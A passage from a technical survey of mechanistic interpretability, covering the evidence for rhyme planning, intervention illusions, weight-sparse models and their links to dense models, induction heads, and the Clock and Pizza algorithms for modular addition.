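The same kind of swap gave the best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku writes a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break.

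In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried this on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using public cross-layer transcoders. The intervention again worked at only one position, but that was almost always the last token before the rhyming word. At the line break it had no effect on the rhyme. Anything added at the last token directly affects the next word, so random features also had their greatest effect there, though it was much smaller. A single effective position is therefore evidence of a plan only if it lies well before the word it affects.

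Jacopin then had the models write the whole line after an intervention at the line break. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end didn't follow it. In a further test, which needed no transcoder, Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the word ending the third line and copied the entire residual stream at the line break from one to the other, in every layer. The fourth line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference within the range of chance.

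Jacopin's experiments show that we can't assume a smaller model that writes rhymes uses the mechanism found in Haiku. They don't refute the finding about Haiku itself, which is a much larger model. The studies also chose features differently. Jacopin selected them by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs through a graph. Jacopin cites *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), in which Hanna and Ameisen report that planning grows stronger in larger Qwen3 models.

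The method also has some problems. At the last token, where the intervention worked, the features that Jacopin was supposedly suppressing weren't active. Setting an inactive feature to a negative value suppresses nothing and instead pushes the model in the opposite direction to the feature's usual output. The best intervention strength also varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups. In one set-up, adding a different feature raised the target word's probability to 33,860 times its normal level, up from 3.5 times. The probability was still below 1 per cent, so large ratios can make a weak effect look impressive.

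### Effects that appear for the wrong reason

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention in their experiments as well as in their graphs. If a feature normally acts by changing where a head attends, that effect is missing from both the prediction and the test, so the two can match perfectly even when the claim is false of the original model running normally. Birardi and Paulo left attention free, which makes their results stronger in this respect. They suspect that effects on attention explain some of their failed swaps.

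Strong interventions may also put the original into a state that no real text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions do this. The change is harmless if the unusual part has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a pathway can mislead researchers. In an invented example, a network stores its input x in two places, a and b, while a third value, c, is always zero. The output is a + 2c, so b has no effect on it. A researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in values from a run on −1:

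| Run | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Input 1, with b and c copied from the other run | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 1, with only the average of b and c copied | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Copying both values has no effect, as it should. Copying only their average lowers both by 1, which makes c nonzero and gives exactly the output for −1. The researcher would conclude that this average carries the input to the output, but the network uses only a. Keeping interventions small wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the change to b and c is smaller than the natural difference between the two runs.

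Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the IOI task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer scored −8 per cent on the same measure. An effect that disappears when researchers patch the whole layer is a warning sign of an illusion but not proof, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at its site. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

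Transcoder features should be less prone to this error. A transcoder learns to reproduce the original's outputs, so it is unlikely to write along a direction that the original never uses. But combining a strongly negative "Texas" with "California" at ten times its usual strength could still have effects that neither has in ordinary text. This is hard to rule out because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so a method for identifying them can't be checked against known cases.

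### Effects that fail to appear

Researchers can also make the opposite error and reject a correct claim, because removing a feature can seem to do nothing even when the graph is right about it. Backup heads are one cause, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also found compensation between whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across a broad range of text, though it was imperfect and noisy. An attribution graph normally shows only the features that are active on a prompt, so it can't show a backup that becomes active only after another feature is removed.

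Compensation may also depend on how much a researcher removes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore measures effects over a range of ablation strengths, whereas most earlier work tested only complete removal. Jacopin found that the best strength could vary 25-fold, so a curve of effects across strengths would be more informative than the effect at one strength.

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score changes greatly with seemingly unimportant details of the ablation method. The published IOI circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name when its discoverers ablated the attention heads outside it. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside it, the preference rose to nearly 150 per cent of the full model's. The replacement value also affects what the experiment tests. Replacing components' activations with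 their average over similar prompts preserves what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, while setting them to zero removes that information too.

### The stand-in as a model organism

Biologists study model organisms such as fruit flies and mice partly to learn about other animals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that researchers use replacement models in the same way. They study the replacement because it is more convenient and assume that the original is similar. Researchers often question this assumption but seldom test it.

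Šekrst and Geld also give the best reply to this argument, which is that researchers observe an intervention's effects in the original model. Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", and if the transcoder had badly misrepresented Haiku's computation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. Someone who studies only mice cannot check a claim about humans in this way.

They conclude that intervention reduces the problem without removing it, because the features still belong to the transcoder. The Dallas swap shows that Haiku responds to the transcoder's "California" features much as it would if it had identified the state as California. It doesn't show that these features match the units Haiku itself uses to represent a state, or that the transcoder captures every pathway Haiku uses to get from Dallas to Austin.

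## Weight-sparse models and their links to dense ones

Weight-sparse training makes a network's own neurons and connections readable, so researchers don't need a transcoder's features to describe it. But the network is a new model, so its circuits still have to be linked to those of a dense model.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A typical model has eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, so it is hard for the model to spread one concept over many of them.

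They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they pruned the model to a circuit:

1. Count every neuron, every attention channel, and every read from or write to a residual channel as a node. Each nonzero weight is an edge between two nodes.
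2. Give every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches, but not the weights, to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low.
4. Take the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its first step takes place in the earliest MLP layer, where two neurons respond to the opening mark. In simplified numbers:

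| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quotation mark | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quotation mark | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the end of the string is constant, so the head attends to the position where the detector is active and copies the type from there. A positive value leads to a double quotation mark and a negative value to a single one. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without starting from the task. They are less optimistic about their other circuits, whose parts have many more connections.

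On average, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Counting edges favors the sparse model, because any set of nodes in it has fewer weights between them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, in small models trained on simple stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. In the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

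Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues have also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

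### Circuits that misdescribe their own model

Before asking whether a circuit transfers to a dense model, we need to know whether it describes the sparse one accurately. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could do the tasks alone and that removing them badly damaged the full model's performance, but they acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test described earlier. Drori found four signs that pruning can produce a circuit the sparse model doesn't use.

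Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version, in which the model continues with "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but the model should have no mechanism for that task at all.

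The second concerns attention. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit for "he" and "she", the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because it keeps only value channels that respond to names, so it copies nothing else. A researcher who studied only this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

Pruning also changes what some nodes represent. One node responds negatively to female names in the pruned circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Another distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning.

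The last sign is that the pruned and original models behave differently on new inputs. Drori pruned a model on prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in these prompts always have different genders, so a circuit can succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81 per cent of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only that rule.

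Layer normalisation may help pruned circuits do well on a task without working as the full model does, because it magnifies the small contributions of the remaining nodes. Circuits became much larger when Drori fixed the normalisation divisors at the full model's values. This did not solve the problem, because it improved behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model and worsened it in another.

These results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. They also don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

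### An error that dense models share

One of Gao and colleagues' circuits made predictions that they could test in the complete network. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat or two if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. A channel detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head attends about equally to all tokens so far, and so computes the detector's average.
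3. A second head compares this average with a threshold and promotes the double bracket if it is high enough.

The model therefore measures how common opening brackets are, not how many there are. In invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.15:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested, short | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
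| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat, after a comment with two unclosed brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets, wrong |

Both predicted errors occurred. The long-list error appeared in the unpruned model, and its size followed the strength of the channel that holds the average. This is good evidence that the circuit describes the sparse model, because pruning had not used such inputs.

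Gao and colleagues then tested dense models of similar ability on long lists, and these made the same error. A researcher who had studied only the sparse model would have predicted a failure in a dense one, which is a useful kind of transfer even if the mechanisms differ.

But a dense model could fail on long nested lists for other reasons. Its attention to the opening brackets might weaken with distance, or it might have seen few long nested lists in training and fall back on the more common single bracket. Models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses. Gao and colleagues found that the losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. Shared errors are therefore likely, and one more is only weak evidence that the models share circuits.

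A sharper test would use inputs for which these explanations predict different results. If a dense model averages over all the text so far, irrelevant text before the list should cause the error as readily as extra entries inside it. If its attention weakens with distance, only the extra entries should cause it. Even if the results pointed to averaging, the dense model might compute the average with different components than the sparse model does.

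### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, linking their residual streams with learned maps called bridges. They placed a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values. A linear decoder converts them back.

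Write dᵢ for the dense model's residual stream at bridge i, sᵢ for the sparse model's, fᵢ for the encoder and gᵢ for the decoder. In addition to the usual loss for predicting text, training minimises three terms:

translation loss = sum over i of error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)

dense-to-sparse loss = sum over i of KL(dense output, output if the sparse model takes over from fᵢ(dᵢ))

sparse-to-dense loss = sum over i of KL(dense output, output if the dense model takes over from gᵢ(sᵢ))

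The first term uses the mean squared error, adjusted for scale. The other two terms come from hybrid runs, in which one model starts the computation and the other finishes it. They penalise small translation errors that change the output. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense sublayers. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP sublayers, which gives 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues train only on those with a single switch from one model to the other.

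This ties the models together more closely than matching outputs would, since each must be able to continue from the other's intermediate state. The sparse model could still compute a matching state differently within a layer, or respond differently once a researcher changes that state.

Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether a change in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. They chose one channel from a sparse circuit and compared its value on the actual prompt with its value on the alternative prompt. They then changed the dense model's activations by:

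change = strength × (alternative value − actual value) × the channel's row in the bridge

The strength runs from 0, which leaves the dense model alone, to 1, which applies the whole difference.

In the first experiment, the channel encodes the quote type just before the last attention layer of a four-layer sparse model. The prompt contained a string opened with a double quotation mark. Shifting the channel towards its single-quote value sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark.

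The second experiment used another sparse model, with bridges to the same dense one. Python needs a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". One channel before the last MLP layer is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should all end in a colon. On a prompt ending in "return True", Gao and colleagues moved this channel towards its "while True" value. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. They describe the result as consistent with a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

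Both results suggest that the dense model has a direction with roughly the same meaning as the sparse channel and that later layers use it. They don't show that the dense model has the rest of the circuit. For the quote task, a researcher could also map the quote detector to the dense model, suppress it there, and see whether a head stops attending to the opening quotation mark.

It would also help to know how much the bridge contributes, because subtracting the dense model's average activations on double-quoted strings from those on single-quoted ones gives a candidate direction for quote type without any sparse model. Each task also has only two plausible answers, so pushing the model towards the other one is less specific than the swap that made Haiku name Sacramento out of all the state capitals.

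Gao and colleagues picked the channels by hand, choosing ones that were important to the task and had a clear meaning, and they call the results "preliminary". Matching a frontier model across all kinds of text would be too expensive, so they suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as refusal or deception.

### Comparing circuits part by part

Another way to look for shared mechanisms is to extract a circuit from each model and count the parts they have in common. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the measured overlap can depend almost entirely on how one counts. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some models were dense, and others had between 25 and 90 per cent of their weights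 at zero, making them far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

For a dense model and a 75 per cent sparse one, Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each circuit. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists with eight heads in common would score 8/12, or 0.67. The table gives the results for proof steps that both models got right:

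| What they compared | Overlap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, with ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.028 with ties broken at random |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 for a random baseline |

Many heads had equal scores, and breaking ties by head number put the same heads on both lists. This produced nearly all of the apparent agreement. A separate method that scored individual weights had no ties at the cut-off, and its overlap for heads was also close to chance. At other levels of sparsity, however, the overlap between groups of connections exceeded the random average.

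Two networks can run the same algorithm on different parts, so low overlap doesn't show that their algorithms differ. In one example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the two circuits worked similarly but used different parts. In each, an attention head selected information from earlier in the prompt, and MLP neurons then promoted the right proof step. Counting shared parts would miss this kind of match, which a sparse stand-in is meant to reveal.

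Sheng and Fu also compared circuits within a model. They looked for what they call bridge nodes (unrelated to Gao and colleagues' learned maps), which appear in the circuit for a proof combining several rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. In the 75 per cent sparse model, ablating these nodes cut accuracy on the combined proofs from 97.5–100 per cent to 29.5–94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99 per cent. So the circuits pick out parts that matter for combining rules.

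They also found the largest shares of bridge nodes in the two training set-ups where reinforcement learning most improved combined proofs. Only two cases support this pattern, and the one with the larger improvement (31 percentage points against 25) had the smaller share of bridge nodes (16 per cent against 34).

The circuit found for a task can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement from GPT-2 Small, using prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group had almost no overlap with those from the other. The dense model may therefore have no single circuit for a task to compare with the sparse model's circuit.

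Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse models, which have fewer connections, use the same circuit for every template, using two Python tasks and Gao and colleagues' models. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks, to a similar extent for the quotation-mark task. The sparse models may just be reusing the same nodes for more purposes. Wu and colleagues leave this open, but a researcher who finds a circuit with one template should at least test it on others before looking for it in a dense model.

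### Explaining one weight at a time

Choosing a task in advance is a limitation because a weight may serve several tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead studied when each weight matters across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which should repair the predictions if the rule is correct, and then only where it didn't apply, which should not.

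One weight in Gao and colleagues' model gives an example of a good result. The rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the removed weight only on those words repaired all of the damage, while restoring it only on other words repaired none.

Some rules fit only the text that the language model had seen, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked them on ten new samples. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights with a good rule:

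| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Individual weights are much easier to explain in sparse models than in dense ones, although most nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule. The rules can describe only nearby tokens, so the true share of explainable weights may be higher. They also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does.

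Examining the input weights of one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model revealed more detail than examining the neuron as a whole. The neuron seems to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

These explanations are hard to carry over to a dense model. The sparse model is readable because a single weight can have an identifiable function, and the dense results suggest that few weights in a dense model do. A researcher could still look in the dense model for features that represent what the rules are about, such as numbers of a certain length.

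### Pruning a trained model is not enough

Deleting most of a dense model's weights would take much less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, and the remaining neurons and heads would have obvious counterparts in the original. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this gives simpler circuits in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights, then trained the pruned models further to recover their accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class.

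| Model | Modularity of the weights | Share of nodes in an average circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 15.8% |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 15.8% |

The modularity score measures how much more cleanly the weights separate into groups than they do after shuffling. It rose almost fourfold, but the circuits grew slightly. Further training explains part of that growth, since a dense control with the same training also had slightly larger circuits. Counted in weights, the pruned circuits were about three and nine times smaller than the dense ones, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

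Zhang required circuits to reproduce their models equally well so that the circuits could be compared. Zhang also stopped layer normalisation from magnifying the remaining nodes, to prevent the cheating that Drori described. Otherwise, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's.

The dense circuits captured what each class depended on. Pruning 70 per cent of the weights without further training cut accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 per cent. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the dense model's alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92 per cent. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit recovered 93 per cent of the lost probability on the correct class, while restoring as many weights elsewhere recovered at most 42 per cent.

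Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around its few connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a model that learned its computation without that limit. If so, the training that makes sparse models readable may also make them compute differently from dense ones. The comparison can't settle this, because Gao and colleagues studied language models on simple coding tasks and Zhang studied image classifiers. Training DeiT-III from scratch with sparse weights would be a fairer test.

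### Splitting a dense model's own weights

A newer approach keeps what the dense model has learned but rewrites its weights as sparser matrices. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For example, a four-by-four matrix of ones has 16 nonzero weights, but it equals a column of four ones times a row of four ones, which have 8 in total. The new unit between the two matrices adds up the four inputs and sends the sum to all four outputs.

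For real matrices, the product is only approximate. The method limits the number of nonzero entries in A and B and minimises:

average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

Here h is an input that the matrix receives on ordinary text, so the approximation is best for typical inputs. Each middle unit reads from a few places and writes to a few others, and researchers can ablate it as they would a transcoder feature.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights:

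| Model | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Split weights | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Split weights, nonzero values fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned version reached a similar loss with less than 1 per cent of the text. Its circuits were about as compact as the sparse model's on two tasks. On two others, including IOI, ablating the sparse model's circuits barely harmed its performance or improved it, while ablating the split model's circuits harmed performance as expected.

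When Yan and colleagues split a matrix exactly into dense factors instead of sparse ones, the circuits needed more connections, so sparsity mattered as well as splitting. They also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

The split model stays closer to the original than a sparse model trained from scratch does, because each pair of factors replaces a known matrix. But a matrix has many possible factorisations, and the sparsest one may not match the steps the original model uses. Yan and colleagues also measured most circuits against the split model's own performance, so those tests don't show that the same units matter in the original. As with LN removal, fine-tuning may also have changed how the model works.

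Yan and colleagues did make one edit in the original GPT-2 Small. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they pushed the output towards "down" and away from "left", using the inputs that one unit reads to determine when the push applied. This raised the model's preference for "down" by 0.216 logits and had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. An edit based on a random unit produced a similar gain but had larger side effects. Because they chose the direction of the push themselves, the experiment tests what the unit responds to but not what it writes.

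Arora, Wu and colleagues use no stand-in model in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through those neurons directly. Their findings don't have to transfer from one model to another, but a badly chosen circuit can still misdescribe the model it came from. One researcher who replied to Drori suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has the same problem as pruned sparse models. The researcher proposed a harsher test, in which a circuit that really explains the behaviour should survive even when an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate and tries to do as much damage as possible.

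## Small models trained from scratch as guides to large ones

Gao and colleagues' bridges connect a sparse model to one particular dense model, but most small stand-ins are trained separately, without any such connection. Researchers try to work out everything the small model does, then look for the same mechanisms in a large model. A finding transfers only if someone also finds the mechanism there.

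### Induction heads in two-layer models

The best-known success of this approach is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. When a token repeats, an induction head predicts whatever followed that token last time. It relies on a first-layer head that copies information about each token to the next position. One-layer models never form induction heads because they have no earlier head to do this copying.

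Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. The rule doesn't depend on which words a text contains, so it should also work on nonsense. They gave the model a series of random tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads attended to the right tokens in the repeats. They also multiplied out the relevant weight matrices to see how strongly a head matches any two tokens and which tokens it promotes when it copies. Both should favour identical tokens, and a summary statistic suggested that they did for every induction head in the model, though Elhage and colleagues weren't sure it was the best one to use.

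Nobody could read the weights of models with MLPs in this way, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

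Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early and suddenly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the difference in loss jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. To test whether the induction heads caused the jump, they changed the architecture to let each key include the previous token's key, which makes the first of the two heads unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

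The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
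| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence from large models consists partly of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random tokens also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines with the same pairing. These heads evidently do more than copy, but a few examples can't show how much of in-context learning such heads explain.

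The last argument was that all the measurements look alike in small and large models, so the mechanism is probably the same. Olsson and colleagues graded this as an analogy and named a serious alternative explanation. Induction heads need two layers to work together, and the sudden change might be the point at which a model learns to combine layers at all. A large model has room for many other circuits that combine layers, and these could form at the same moment and account for much of the in-context learning.

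### What few-shot learning depends on

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used "in-context learning" in its more common sense of few-shot learning. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and the model had to complete an eleventh.

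They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the averaged output. A head scores highly if this restores the right answer.

Induction heads and function vector heads are easy to confuse. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the strongest effects in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attend to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would be expected to. But several of them don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both roles. However, a typical function vector head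 scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so a researcher who ablates the top induction heads will soon be ablating function vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated the top induction heads while leaving the top function vector heads intact, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing function vector heads still harmed it greatly. This gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

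The order was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with at least 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, although less clearly in the larger ones. The 2022 claim therefore partly holds for the quantity they measured, but it fails for few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by "in-context learning".

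The training history suggests why the earlier evidence was misleading. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and gradually stopped behaving like them. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function vector head become an induction head. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared but kept rising long afterwards. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their evidence was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training.

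Induction heads still matter a great deal for some tasks in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the pattern of an artificial sequence from the prompt alone. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse, while removing the same number of random heads did little harm. The experiment set the heads' output to zero, which is harsher than replacing it with an average, as Yin and Steinhardt did. Because the control heads were chosen at random, some of the damage could come from heads that do both jobs.

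The existence of induction heads has transferred very well from small models to large ones, but the estimate of their importance has not. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence that GPT-2 makes some induction heads in a different way. Suppose "Aunt" is the fifth token of a text and "Sally" is the sixth. When GPT-2 reaches "Aunt" again, an earlier head finds the first "Aunt" and copies its position, 5, to the current token. The induction head moves this one step forward and attends to position 6. Unlike in the two-layer model, no information about "Aunt" has to move to "Sally". This works only if the model writes positions into its residual stream, which GPT-2 does but Olsson and colleagues' own models did not. Both types of head behave alike on repeated random tokens, so testing a large model on such tokens can identify an induction head but can't show that it works the same way as one in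 the two-layer model.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Researchers like the task because small networks learn it perfectly and the solution is mathematically neat. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does it, a method that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the Clock algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, it adds 10 and 3 like this:

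1. Represent each number as a point on a circle, 30 degrees per hour. So 10 lies at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 lies at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. Add the angles using the identities from school trigonometry. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The new sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. Compare the result with every possible answer. A cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 belong to 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

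The second step multiplies one input by the other, which attention layers can do. Zhong and colleagues trained a nearly identical network in which every head had to attend equally to all positions. It also learned the task, but with a method they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at 15 degrees. The midpoint always lies on a line at half the angle of the answer, so doubling its angle gives 30 degrees and the answer 1. This requires no multiplication, only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute.

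The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that makes the two methods easy to distinguish. If two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre of the circle and its direction is hard to read. Three sums with the same answer therefore get different scores:

| Sum | Clock's score for the answer 1 | Pizza's score for the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
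| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |

Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with equal attention but not in the ordinary one. The equal-attention network compensates for the weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. It was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

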